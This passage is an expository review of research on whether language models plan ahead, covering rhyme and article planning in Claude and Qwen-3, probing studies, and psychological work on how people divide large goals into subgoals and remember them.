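The forum commenter who tried the tiger and orangutan prompts on GPT-3 took the result as evidence that language models consider more than the next token, but he saw a flaw in his example. He had described the two animals in different words, and a phrase like "colored orange" might favour "a" through simple word statistics, even if the model had not anticipated "tiger". He would have preferred a prompt in which one arbitrary token at the start decides whether the final word begins with a vowel.

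In 2023, Pal and colleagues moved the argument from outputs to hidden states. Using a method called Future Lens, they showed that a hidden state at a single position can contain information about tokens beyond the next one. The commenter soon cited this as proof that language models aren't myopic, but Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues didn't call it planning. Later work on Gemma by Rofin and colleagues suggests that most such information consists of breadcrumbs.

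In ordinary prose, these forecasts also quickly become less accurate with distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three large models continue passages from a large text collection, then trained probes to predict the tokens up to eight places ahead. Accuracy fell with each additional place, and at eight the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

### Planning a rhyme in Claude

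In 2025, researchers found such a case in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected that Claude had improvised the line and looked for a rhyme when it reached the end.

Researchers built an approximation of Claude out of features, which are patterns in the hidden states that each respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another and the output. Because an approximation can be wrong, they tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Claude itself.

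At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The features that activated them represented the sound at the end of the first line. Claude seems to have had at least two candidates for the rhyme. (According to *Before the Choice*, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) have since found traces of correct but unused continuations in the hidden states of models on several other tasks.)

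When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the earlier words also changed. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the new lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line no longer had the comparison beginning with "like a", which leads naturally to a rabbit but not to a habit. The researchers also traced the word "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted it through features for comparisons.

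The researchers could even insert a plan for a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they added a feature for "green" from another poem at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. On the carrot couplet, they tried the intervention at one token after another, and it had an effect only at the line break.

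Claude therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, at least on these poems. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the result as evidence that a next-token predictor can look more than one token ahead, and describes it as planning over a single line. It is less clear how often Claude plans like this. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether their method had missed some or Claude hadn't planned. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

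### Predicting the animal in a story

Dong and colleagues (2025) made a broader claim. They had language models write stories, probed the models' hidden states on the prompts for information about the text that would follow, and treated successful probes as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such experiment and added a causal test.

Researchers gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Dong and colleagues used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It did nearly as well on two of the Qwen-3 models and scored below 0.5 on the others. Guessing among the four animals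 would score about 0.25 at best.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the hidden states at that last token with those from a story that had led to a different animal. If these states contained the model's choice, the second animal should have appeared in the first story. It did in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and the animal usually didn't change. The swap affected Llama 3 somewhat more than the Qwen-3 models.

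The probe may have detected something in the story that makes a particular animal likely. A forest setting, for example, might suggest a fox, and the model could predict "fox" from the earlier text when it reaches the noun. In that case, the replacement experiment wouldn't change the animal, because the rest of the prompt stays the same. The choice may also be spread over several positions, so the test doesn't fully rule out forward planning.

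There was little sign of backward planning either. One model generated a sentence in which "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage, but "small" and "curious" describe many animals, so a model can generate those words before it has selected "fox".

### Articles in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments compare five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, write descriptions of 458 professions and objects, then checked the descriptions by hand and rewrote some. Of the 458 nouns, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall, which is how often the model is right on "a" nouns and on "an" nouns separately.

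All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models never got it right, the 4B and 8B models were in between, and only the 14B model exceeded 0.8. In a similar test with "is" and "are", the small models sometimes got the number right but didn't use it to choose the verb. For example, after a story in which all but one of the dogs leave, they wrote that there "are 1 dog".

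To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's computation into features much like those in the Claude study. In a typical case, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They strengthened other features that promote "an", which made the article more likely. The "accountant" features also responded to the word in many kinds of contexts, so they weren't specialised for planning.

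Setting the planning features to zero made models that had correctly chosen "an" less likely to do so. Where models had failed to choose "an", making the features five times as strong greatly improved their performance. Neither change made much difference to "a", presumably because a model can get that right by default. The same changes to randomly chosen features occasionally hurt performance but never improved it.

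Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly because the two representations happen to be similar. They repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. The effects were much weaker, which suggests that the model uses an intermediate step to match the article to the noun.

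In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe that step in three other models with one to three billion parameters. The models represent whether a word starts with a vowel sound along a single direction in the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. This direction follows sound rather than spelling, grouping "hour" with the vowels and "university" with the consonants. Kim and Lee also made up 500 tokens that had never occurred in training and put them into a Chinese sentence for the models to translate. Changing only the part of these tokens' numbers that represents the first sound shifted the models' preference from "a" to "an", so the models can't merely have memorised pairs like "an accountant". The noun was already in the prompt, which may be why such small models could choose the right article, while Qwen-3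 models of a similar size failed when they had to infer the noun.

There is decent evidence that pretraining alone can teach a model to choose an article to suit a later noun. The Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had been further trained on instructions, but the base models, which had only been pretrained, recalled "an" slightly better than those models at 1.7 billion parameters and above. The further training did help a great deal with "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen didn't trace the mechanism in the base models.

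### Couplets in Qwen-3

A couplet requires planning over a longer stretch. Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on varied topics, then asked the five models to complete the couplets. The 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if words with matching vowels, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

Tracing the features revealed a different process from the one found in Claude. The larger models began the second line with little sign of a plan. As they approached its end, features that respond to the last few words of a line of poetry became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound it had to match. This is a reasonable way to write a couplet and needs hardly any foresight. When the researchers switched these features on early in the second line, all but the smallest model produced a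 rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

Still, the rhyme sound at the end of the first line could have influenced the whole second line. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for that sound and boosted those for a sound from another couplet. The larger models then ended the line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That rate is fairly good for models that often fail to rhyme, and the result counts as forward planning. The words in the middle of the line changed too.

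To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed line and asked the model to fill it in. While they kept boosting the new sound, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines. Without the boost, it completed the changed line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. So the changed line doesn't seem to have led up to the new rhyme. However, their rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, and a more complete intervention might have had more effect on the middle of the line.

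There were hints of planning over shorter stretches. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the model had started the phrase that contains it. Boosting a feature for "night" in the middle of an unrelated children's story led the model to write that a girl "saw a cat in the night". Boosting the feature for "dream" tended to produce phrases like "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts gave a coherent sentence that contained the word and had adapted to it.

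Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs a separate method for each kind of preparation. A model may therefore learn it only after exhausting easier ways to lower the loss. They also mention teacher forcing as a possible cause, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it.

### Is the rhyme a plan or a reminder?

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models from a billion parameters up. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference at a single token of a new poem. In most models, this produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymes without the intervention.

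In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words leading up to the rhyme changed along with it, which looks like backward planning.

To measure the effect, Maar and colleagues took second lines, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model guess the missing last word. In all 23 models, the guess belonged to the right rhyme family more often than chance. However, a poem about darkness makes "night" more likely without any plan, because both lines have the same subject. A model that settled on "light" only when it wrote "golden" would also do well on this test. Comparing steered lines with unsteered ones controls for the subject, since the first line stays the same, but it doesn't show how early the model chose its rhyme.

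In Claude, steering worked at the line break, where there is no word to look up, so the model must have put the rhyme information there itself. Steering at the final word of the first line would be weaker evidence of planning, because changing the hidden states there is much like replacing "fright" with "fear" in the prompt. Even a model that doesn't compute the rhyme until the last moment would then rhyme with "fear".

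Ma and Rui compared the two places in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They ran a model on a first line ending in one word, copied in a hidden state from a run on the same line with a different last word, and checked which of the two words the second line rhymed with. The table shows how often it rhymed with the word from the copied run when they replaced the hidden states in all layers at the given position.

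| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma 3 27B used information at the line break. The others continued to rely on the word itself. Probes did not reveal this difference. In the largest model of each family, they could predict the coming rhyme from the line break far better than they could predict the eighth token of ordinary prose. Qwen and Llama evidently had the rhyme information at the line break but did not use it, which illustrates why Hanna and Ameisen ask for causal evidence.

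In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around the thirtieth of 62 layers. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention separately. Copying the output of these five heads along the route from the last word produced 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state in the best single layer. The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between this model and the rest. The cause is unknown, though it can't be size alone, since the 70B Llama model doesn't show this transfer.

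Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme changed, but not whether the rest of the line led up to it. Their result therefore supports forward planning in Gemma 3 27B but doesn't show whether the model plans backward. So far, the evidence that a model builds a whole line around its last word comes mainly from research on Claude.

### Answers that appear at the last step

Rhymes and articles are local, and people are usually more interested in whether a model plans a solution. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this while models wrote out their reasoning. They trained a probe, Tele-Lens, to predict at each token the model's final answer, the tokens that would follow and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks, from general knowledge to competition mathematics, and two models, Qwen3 32B and a 7B model that they had trained on the tasks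 with reinforcement learning.

One of the tasks was parity, where the task is to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The models go through the list and keep a running count. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 for both models, which is about chance. Right after the last digit, the probability rose to 0.94 for Qwen3 32B and 0.97 for the smaller model.

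This is surprising because the whole list is in the prompt. When one digit was left, the model had already written down the count so far and needed only to check that digit, but its hidden states showed no trace of the answer until it had written out the check. In another task, the model had to say whether two points lie on the same loop of connections. Again, the answer appeared in the hidden states only once the written reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

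On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe's predictions often gave some indication of the answer within the first few tokens. Xu, Yu and colleagues don't think this comes from a reasoning plan. On almost all tasks, the early prediction was less accurate than the model's answer when told to respond without any reasoning, and much less accurate than its answer after reasoning. The early prediction was still useful. When they let Qwen3 32B skip its reasoning whenever that prediction had high confidence, it did so on 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems, and its average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

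The other two predictions were also mostly poor. For the 7B model, the next two tokens were among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time, and accuracy generally fell for later tokens. The length of the reasoning was hard to predict, except on parity and a similar task with lists of numbers. In those two tasks, longer lists take longer to work through, so the probe could infer the length of the reasoning from the input, which someone who looked only at parity might have mistaken for evidence of a plan.

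Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that language models have a short planning horizon. This seems right about the results a model will reach but less certain about the methods it will use. A person adding up a long column of figures has a plan without knowing the total. Likewise, a model could have settled on counting the digits one by one without knowing the final count. The probe worked further ahead on parity and the loops than on the other tasks, because the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Failing to detect a plan with a probe also doesn't prove that there is none, though this probe could clearly detect the answer once the count was complete.

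### Why models plan phrases but not answers

A model can get the word "accountant" from its description by a single association, and the sound of a rhyme from one earlier word, so it can look up either within a few layers. Changing any digit in a list reverses its parity, so the model would need many steps within a single forward pass to compute it. Without written reasoning, the models' answers on parity were close to random, much as models reached a depth limit on the graph problems.

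The information also becomes useful at different times. A model that hasn't settled on "accountant" will assign less probability to the correct next token. When a model is counting digits, the next token depends on the next digit and the count so far, so knowing the final answer wouldn't help predict it. The answer is useful only at the end, when the written count has already made it easy. We should therefore expect next-token training to produce small plans for phrases, but not an early answer to a long calculation. Pre-caching could in principle produce the answer early, but Wu and colleagues measured only a small myopia gap in a small model, though the gap grew with model size.

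Board games show the influence of the training target more clearly. To predict which moves are legal in Othello, a network needs to know the current board but not what will happen next, and researchers found a representation of the current board in Othello-GPT. Choosing a good move in chess usually requires considering the opponent's reply. dxu had expected AlphaZero's network, which learns to reproduce the results of a search, to learn something like looking ahead. Ma and Rui report that Jenner and colleagues (2024) have since found mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. The finding supports dxu's view that a network can learn to look ahead within one forward pass. A network may not learn the same skill from human prose, though, because most words in a sentence are easy to predict without knowing how the sentence will end, while almost every chess move depends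 on what could come after it.

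## How do people pursue goals too large to hold in mind?

People build houses and finish doctorates even though they can't hold a long calculation in their heads. In a dialogue with habryka, dxu suggested from introspection that people focus on the hardest or most confusing part of a problem, solve it, and use the result to fill a gap in the larger problem. dxu described this as going up and down the ladder of abstraction.

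If people pursue large goals by dividing them into smaller problems, they must gain a lot from dividing a problem, know where to divide it, and be able to return to the larger problem afterwards. Psychologists have tested all three, but mostly separately and seldom on tasks that last longer than an afternoon.

### A few items, some of them large

Working memory is the information a person can keep in mind while using it. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its limit at about four items for a typical adult. But a single item can be a group of smaller ones, which psychologists call a chunk. The digits 1 9 4 5 1 0 6 6 are eight items when read separately, but only two for someone who recognizes 1945 as the end of World War II and 1066 as the year of the Battle of Hastings.

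William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 how much chunks matter to experts. They gave chess players five seconds to look at a position, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master's advantage almost disappeared. The master therefore owed his advantage mainly to years of play, which had taught him to see several pieces as one familiar pattern, rather than to a much better memory in general.

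A person planning to renovate a house can hold "do the kitchen" in mind as one item, without thinking about the pipes and cupboards. Thinking about those details pushes something else out of mind. Since people can hold only about four items at once, they need short names for large parts of the job and have to think through the details of each part one at a time.

### Plans inside plans

In 1960, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described a plan as a hierarchy that controls the order of a person's actions. On their account, people carry out a plan by breaking its abstract parts into smaller ones until they reach actions they can take directly. *Cognitive Processes in Planning* (Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, 1978) points out that Miller, Galanter and Pribram said little about how people form such plans.

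Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied one method, means-ends analysis. The solver looks for an action that would reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal. If something blocks that action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, which may have obstacles of its own.

The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose the player wants to move four disks from peg A to peg C. Before disk 4, the largest, can go to C, disk 3 must go to B. Before that, disk 2 must go to C, and before that, disk 1 must go to B. Only disk 1 can move right away, so the player has to set and postpone three goals before making the first move.

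Planning programs used similar ideas. Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974) ranked the conditions for each action by importance and planned first with only the most important ones. If a robot had to push a box into another room, the program could first choose a route through the rooms, then check whether the doors were open, and then work out where the robot should stand. If the details made a plan impossible, the program went back up a level and looked for another plan.

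### What a subgoal saves

Richard Korf, a computer scientist, worked out in 1987 how much a planner could gain from this. Suppose a problem takes *d* steps with *b* choices at each. Trying every sequence costs about *b* to the power *d*. If the planner already knows a subgoal every *k* steps and can solve each stretch separately, the cost is only

$$\frac{d}{k}\, b^{k}$$

With three choices at each of twelve steps, a full search covers 531,441 sequences. Setting a subgoal every three steps replaces it with four searches of 27 sequences each, or 108 in total. Doubling the number of steps raises the full search to about 282 billion sequences and the search with subgoals to 216. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* formally proves that hierarchical planning can turn exponential growth into linear growth in this way, but adds that the necessary assumptions would be hard to guarantee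 in general.

One assumption is that the stretches don't affect each other. If the route to the first subgoal matters later on, then in the worst case any of the 27 routes in each stretch may be the only one that suits the rest. The planner then has 27 × 27 × 27 × 27 = 531,441 combinations to search again, so the subgoals don't reduce the search at all. Real problems usually fall between this worst case and full independence.

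Korf (1985) studied problems in which a solver must undo one subgoal to reach the next. On a Rubik's Cube, for example, a person who has put a few pieces in place has to disturb them to place another. Korf's program learned macro-operators, which are fixed sequences of moves that disturb the finished pieces and restore them by the end. A person who has memorised such a sequence can treat it as one move, much as a chess master treats several pieces as one pattern.

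The best plan for several goals may also differ from a combination of the best plans for each. Seifert, a researcher at the University of Michigan, criticised artificial intelligence models of planning for ignoring this, and noted that people seem able to characterise a set of goals as a whole.

Korf's formula also assumes that the planner already knows the subgoals. Suppose there are 20 candidates for each of the three intermediate points in the twelve-step problem. Trying every combination from scratch would take 8,000 × 108, or 864,000 sequences, which is more than a search without subgoals. A planner that remembers which candidates connect needs at most 1,647, because it searches once from the start and once from each of the 60 candidates. But that planner has to keep track of dozens of partial results, which people do badly without paper. The formula therefore shows why subgoals are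 useful, but not how people with small working memories find good ones.

### A day of errands

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, at the RAND Corporation, studied how people plan by giving five people six versions of an errand problem each and recording them thinking aloud, for a total of 30 transcripts. In the transcript they analyse, a man plans his day using a map of the town. In the problem, he has just finished at a health club at 11:00 and must collect his car by 5:30. He would like to see a film at 1:00, 3:00 or 5:00, and has ten other errands, including lunch with a friend and getting medicine for his dog. The researchers had deliberately given him more than they thought anyone could fit in.

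This man sorted his errands into important and less important ones and then immediately looked for the errand closest to the health club, whereas a top-down planner would have decided on a general route first. While checking distances, he noticed that several errands were in the southeast of town, and only then decided to treat them as a group. A moment later he saw that there was also a cinema near his car, so he took the film out of the group and settled how the day would end, although he had no plan for the middle.

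The experimenter then mentioned a nearby restaurant and flower shop that the participant had overlooked. He divided the town into a northwest and a southeast group and began to plan the northwest group street by street. Then it occurred to him that vegetables bought in the morning would rot. Without the grocery, the northwest group didn't have enough in it to fill the time until lunch, so this one detail led him to give up the division and return to his earlier plan for the day.

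He eventually reached the southeast, mostly by choosing one convenient errand after another, and did several less important ones on the way. By two o'clock in his imagined day, he had only the groceries and the film left, with an hour to wait. He decided that vegetables don't perish like ice cream and bought them before the film after all. He completed every errand and was annoyed to have 25 minutes left over.

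Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth call this opportunistic planning. In their model, many small "specialists" monitor a shared record of decisions, and each adds a decision whenever it finds something there it can use. One specialist might detect that three shops are close together, and another might then add a decision to visit them as a group. The decisions can concern any part of the day, at any level of detail.

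The transcript fits dxu's description of moving up and down quite well. The important difference is that dxu zooms in on the hardest part, while this man worked on whatever part looked easiest to develop, and what he learned there sometimes replaced the larger plan instead of filling a gap in it. A good argument for working this way is that a detail noticed by accident may suggest a better plan, while someone who always starts from a fixed overall plan can only produce versions of it. The argument for top-down planning is that it puts less strain on memory, since one can attend to a single part of the hierarchy at a time.

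People sometimes plan from the top down. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth cite a 1977 study in which people planning dinner parties seemed to choose the kind of dinner first, then the courses, the dishes and what to serve with them. They suggest the order depends on how familiar and constrained the problem is. But they also cite an expert geneticist who changed his experiments a lot in response to what he happened to observe, so expertise alone doesn't make planning orderly.

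The evidence for their model is rather thin. They chose this transcript because it illustrated their points, although they describe it as typical of the 30. The experimenter's interruption prompted one of the clearest changes of level. A model with an open-ended number of specialists, any of which may act at any time, could also describe almost any transcript. Still, this one makes it hard to believe that people always finish the outline before they start on the details.

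### Getting back to the larger goal

Focusing on a detail is useful only if one can return to the larger problem. In *Memory for goals* (2002), Altmann and Trafton treat goals as ordinary memories that fade and interfere with each other. Early theories often assumed instead that people keep goals in a stack, which makes returning easy because each new subgoal goes on top and finishing it uncovers the goal underneath. Altmann and Trafton argue that the stack was originally a convenience for programmers, which psychologists later mistook for a fact about the mind.

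In their model, the most active goal in memory directs what a person does, and its activation is

$$m = \ln\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where *n* is how often the person has brought the goal to mind and *T* is how long ago it was formed. A goal that comes to mind ten times in its first second has an activation of 2.30. If the person then thinks about other things, it falls to 1.15 by the tenth second.

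Old goals fade too, but slowly, so a person setting a new goal needs time to make it stronger than what remains of them. If they spend too long on it, the goal becomes so strong that it intrudes after they have finished with it. To recall a goal that newer ones have overtaken, a person needs a cue, something they connected with the goal before setting it aside and then encounter again. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks can serve as cues. A player who decides that disk 3 must go to B is looking at disk 3 at the time, and sees it again after moving the disk above it.

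Altmann and Trafton tested a simulation of this process against data from an earlier experiment by other researchers. People solving the four-disk puzzle in the fewest possible moves took 9.7 seconds before the first move, 6.6 before the ninth and 5.4 before the thirteenth. Before each of the remaining moves, they took between 2.0 and 3.1 seconds. Before the three slow moves, the simulation was setting up a new series of goals, and each series was shorter than the last because the largest disks were already in place. The simulation accounted for 99% of the variation in these times, and 95% for the five-disk puzzle.

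A model with a perfect stack fitted the times equally well. But it never loses a goal, so it always finds the shortest solution, which people don't always do. After fitting their simulation to the times, Altmann and Trafton used it unchanged to predict how many moves people would need on average.

| Disks | Fewest possible moves | Simulation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

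Adding one disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution but nearly triples the number of moves people make, because they have more chances to retrieve the wrong goal. Altmann and Trafton also ran the simulation without letting it retrieve old goals, so it had to replan from the position on the board. It still matched people's times reasonably well with four disks, but with five it accounted for only 52% of the variation.

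This is good evidence that people's goals are fallible memories. It is weaker evidence about the cues, because Altmann and Trafton showed only that the disks would suffice as cues and did not test what happens without them. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people find subgoals, because the experimenters had guided participants towards the method.

The model also explains why restating a problem to oneself helps, since each repetition raises *n* and keeps the goal easier to recall than its competitors. A note on the desk would have much the same effect because it supplies a cue.

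### Choosing what to leave out and where to stop

People can also make a problem smaller by leaving things out of their mental picture of it. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), by Mark Ho and colleagues, participants found their way through mazes on a screen and reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to be more aware of obstacles that mattered to a good route than of those that didn't.

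In Ho and colleagues' theory, a good simplified map leads to a plan that works well in the real maze while including few obstacles, since each one takes up attention. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible maps, from the empty one to the complete one. Comparing them all to find the best would take far more work than planning on the full map, so people must have some quicker way of telling what they can ignore. The theory doesn't establish what it is.

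Some of the same researchers applied this kind of reasoning to subgoals. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone going from work to a post office. The person rarely makes this trip, but stops at a certain café every morning and can easily plan a route from there. Going through the café may take a little longer but still be worthwhile because it requires less planning.

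They express this as

$$V(s) = \max_{z}\,\{\,R(s,z) + V(z)\,\}$$

Here *s* is where the person is, and *z* is the next place to aim for, either a subgoal or the final goal. *R* is minus the length of the route to *z*, minus the time needed to plan it. Suppose the direct route is 8 streets long and takes 20 units of time to plan, while the café route is 10 streets long and takes 7. The totals are −28 and −17, so the café route is better.

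A good set of subgoals has the highest *V* when averaged over all the trips a person might have to make. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) explains that this favours a downtown train station, which lies on many good routes, over a friend's home across town, which is useful only for visiting that friend. The best subgoals are often bottlenecks, such as the one place that connects two halves of a map.

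Whether a subgoal helps also depends on how the person searches. Correa and colleagues tried several search methods on a simple grid, with the midpoint of the route as a subgoal. Two systematic methods needed less computation with the subgoal, but a random walk needed more, because a random walker will probably reach the goal without passing through the midpoint.

To test the theory, they compared several accounts of how people divide tasks on all 11,117 distinct networks that connect eight points, then collected responses from 806 people on 30 of these networks, chosen at random. Among theories of what an ideal planner would do, theirs matched the responses best, but a simple rule matched them even better. The rule picks the points with the highest betweenness centrality, meaning those that most often lie on the shortest paths between other points.

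Correa and colleagues see this as support for their theory, since the rule gives nearly the same answer with little computation. That seems reasonable, and it avoids having to plan everything just to find out how to plan. But calculating betweenness exactly requires knowing the whole network. People might estimate it roughly from experience, by noticing which places they often pass through on the way to somewhere else. An eight-point network is also small enough to learn completely, unlike all the possible steps in a doctorate.

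### How far ahead people look

Experts may need fewer subgoals if they can see further ahead. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues tested this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) with a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which uses the same game. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to people's moves and found that stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. Stronger players were also better at remembering and rebuilding positions, like the master in the chess experiment.

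In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the model of an expert is based on people who had played for hours. It searches 636 positions before each move and looks about five moves ahead, which covers a tiny part of the game. The model of a newcomer searches less deeply and evaluates positions more simply. So practice improves judgement as well as depth, and the two are hard to separate from outside. A player who recognises a strong position at a glance doesn't need to search from there to the end of the game.

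People save effort by ignoring most moves. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, participants looked for winning moves in similar games and could first try moves on a practice board. They tried only a limited number, yet their accuracy fell much more slowly than the difficulty of the positions rose. They concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had made possible. This often made them miss the opponent's winning moves, but in simulations it still worked better than the alternatives.

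People don't plan to a fixed depth either. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles in which people collected gems along a route. Each puzzle required looking at least a certain number of steps ahead, from one to eight. At every level, people's first attempts best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. People apparently noticed how much foresight a puzzle needed and planned about that far ahead. This counts against the idea that people reach distant goals mainly by planning far ahead. Even eight steps is very little compared with a year's work, and the study had to infer planning depth from the gems people collected before they first turned back.

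### Learning from results that come late

habryka's account of good reasoning habits depends on people learning from feedback that comes late, which is difficult. A student who fails to prove a theorem after an hour can't easily tell which of a hundred thoughts was the bad one.

Reinforcement learning provides one answer. In a simple version, the learner estimates how promising each situation is and adjusts that estimate towards the estimate for the next situation. Suppose a reward comes after twelve steps and the learner repeats the same route. The first run improves only the last estimate, the second run also improves the one before it, and so on, so it takes twelve runs for the reward to affect the first estimate. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the learner can treat a sequence of steps that ends at a subgoal as a single action. If the route is divided into four sequences of three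 steps, it takes only four runs. The learner still has to learn the steps within each sequence, so it also gives itself a small reward, called a pseudo-reward, for reaching the subgoal.

In 2009, the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain divides large goals into subgoals and treats reaching each subgoal as a kind of reward, called a pseudo-reward. Ribas-Fernandes, Botvinick and colleagues (2011) later looked for a brain response to pseudo-rewards. Participants steered a truck on a screen to pick up a package and deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a place further from the truck, but the whole trip stayed the same length. The subgoal was then further away, while the final reward was unaffected. Participants' brain activity after these jumps resembled the response to disappointing news about a reward.

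The result fits hierarchical reinforcement learning and shows that people keep track of progress towards a subgoal. It doesn't show that they discovered the subgoal from the outcome of earlier trips, because the experimenters had told them to fetch the package. Correa and colleagues make a similar distinction in the wider literature between findings that people readily use a hierarchy to learn faster when the task provides one and studies of where hierarchies come from.

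The Tower of Hanoi puzzle provides a little evidence that people pick up habits without instruction. Altmann and Trafton report that players quickly learn not to move the same disk twice in a row, and to put disk 1 on top of disk 2 after moving disk 2. But players see the effects of a bad move within seconds. Altmann and Trafton's simulation also has these habits built in, so it can't explain how people learn them.

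Habits that help only after weeks, such as restating a problem before returning to it, are much harder to study. A person may learn them from a teacher, copy them from a colleague, or work out the cause of a single memorable failure, and none of these requires slowly adjusting estimates over many attempts. To test habryka's account, researchers would have to follow people for months on tasks whose results arrive late, and compare those who get only the results with those who also get advice on their method.

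## Can a model move between plan and detail by writing its reasoning out?

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input, so the next forward pass can build on it. This lets a network with a fixed number of layers do calculations of almost any length by writing a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. In principle, a model could also write a plan, work through one part of it and then return to the plan. How well models do this depends on their training and on how much of the earlier text is in their input while they work on a detail.

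### Written tokens as extra depth

A model can pass the results of its last layer to later positions only through the token it writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. But the model then runs the token through all its layers, so a model with 30 layers can do up to 6,000 layers of computation in sequence while it writes 200 tokens, compared with only 30 if it answers immediately.

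Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied this with arithmetic where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by a prime number. With 7 as the prime, the model solves (2 + 3) × (4 + 6) by writing 5 × (4 + 6), then 5 × 3, and then 1. On each line it does one operation and copies the rest, which takes only a few layers however long the original expression was.

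Feng and colleagues prove that a five-layer transformer can solve such expressions of any length by writing out the steps, and that a four-layer one can do the same for systems of linear equations. Without the written steps, no transformer of fixed depth can solve these problems at every length, unless its hidden states grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from the number of operations that must be done in sequence rather than the amount of arithmetic, since a forward pass over a long text does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel.

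The impossibility proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. For NC¹, the depth of the circuits may grow slowly with the length of the input.

### How many steps are enough?

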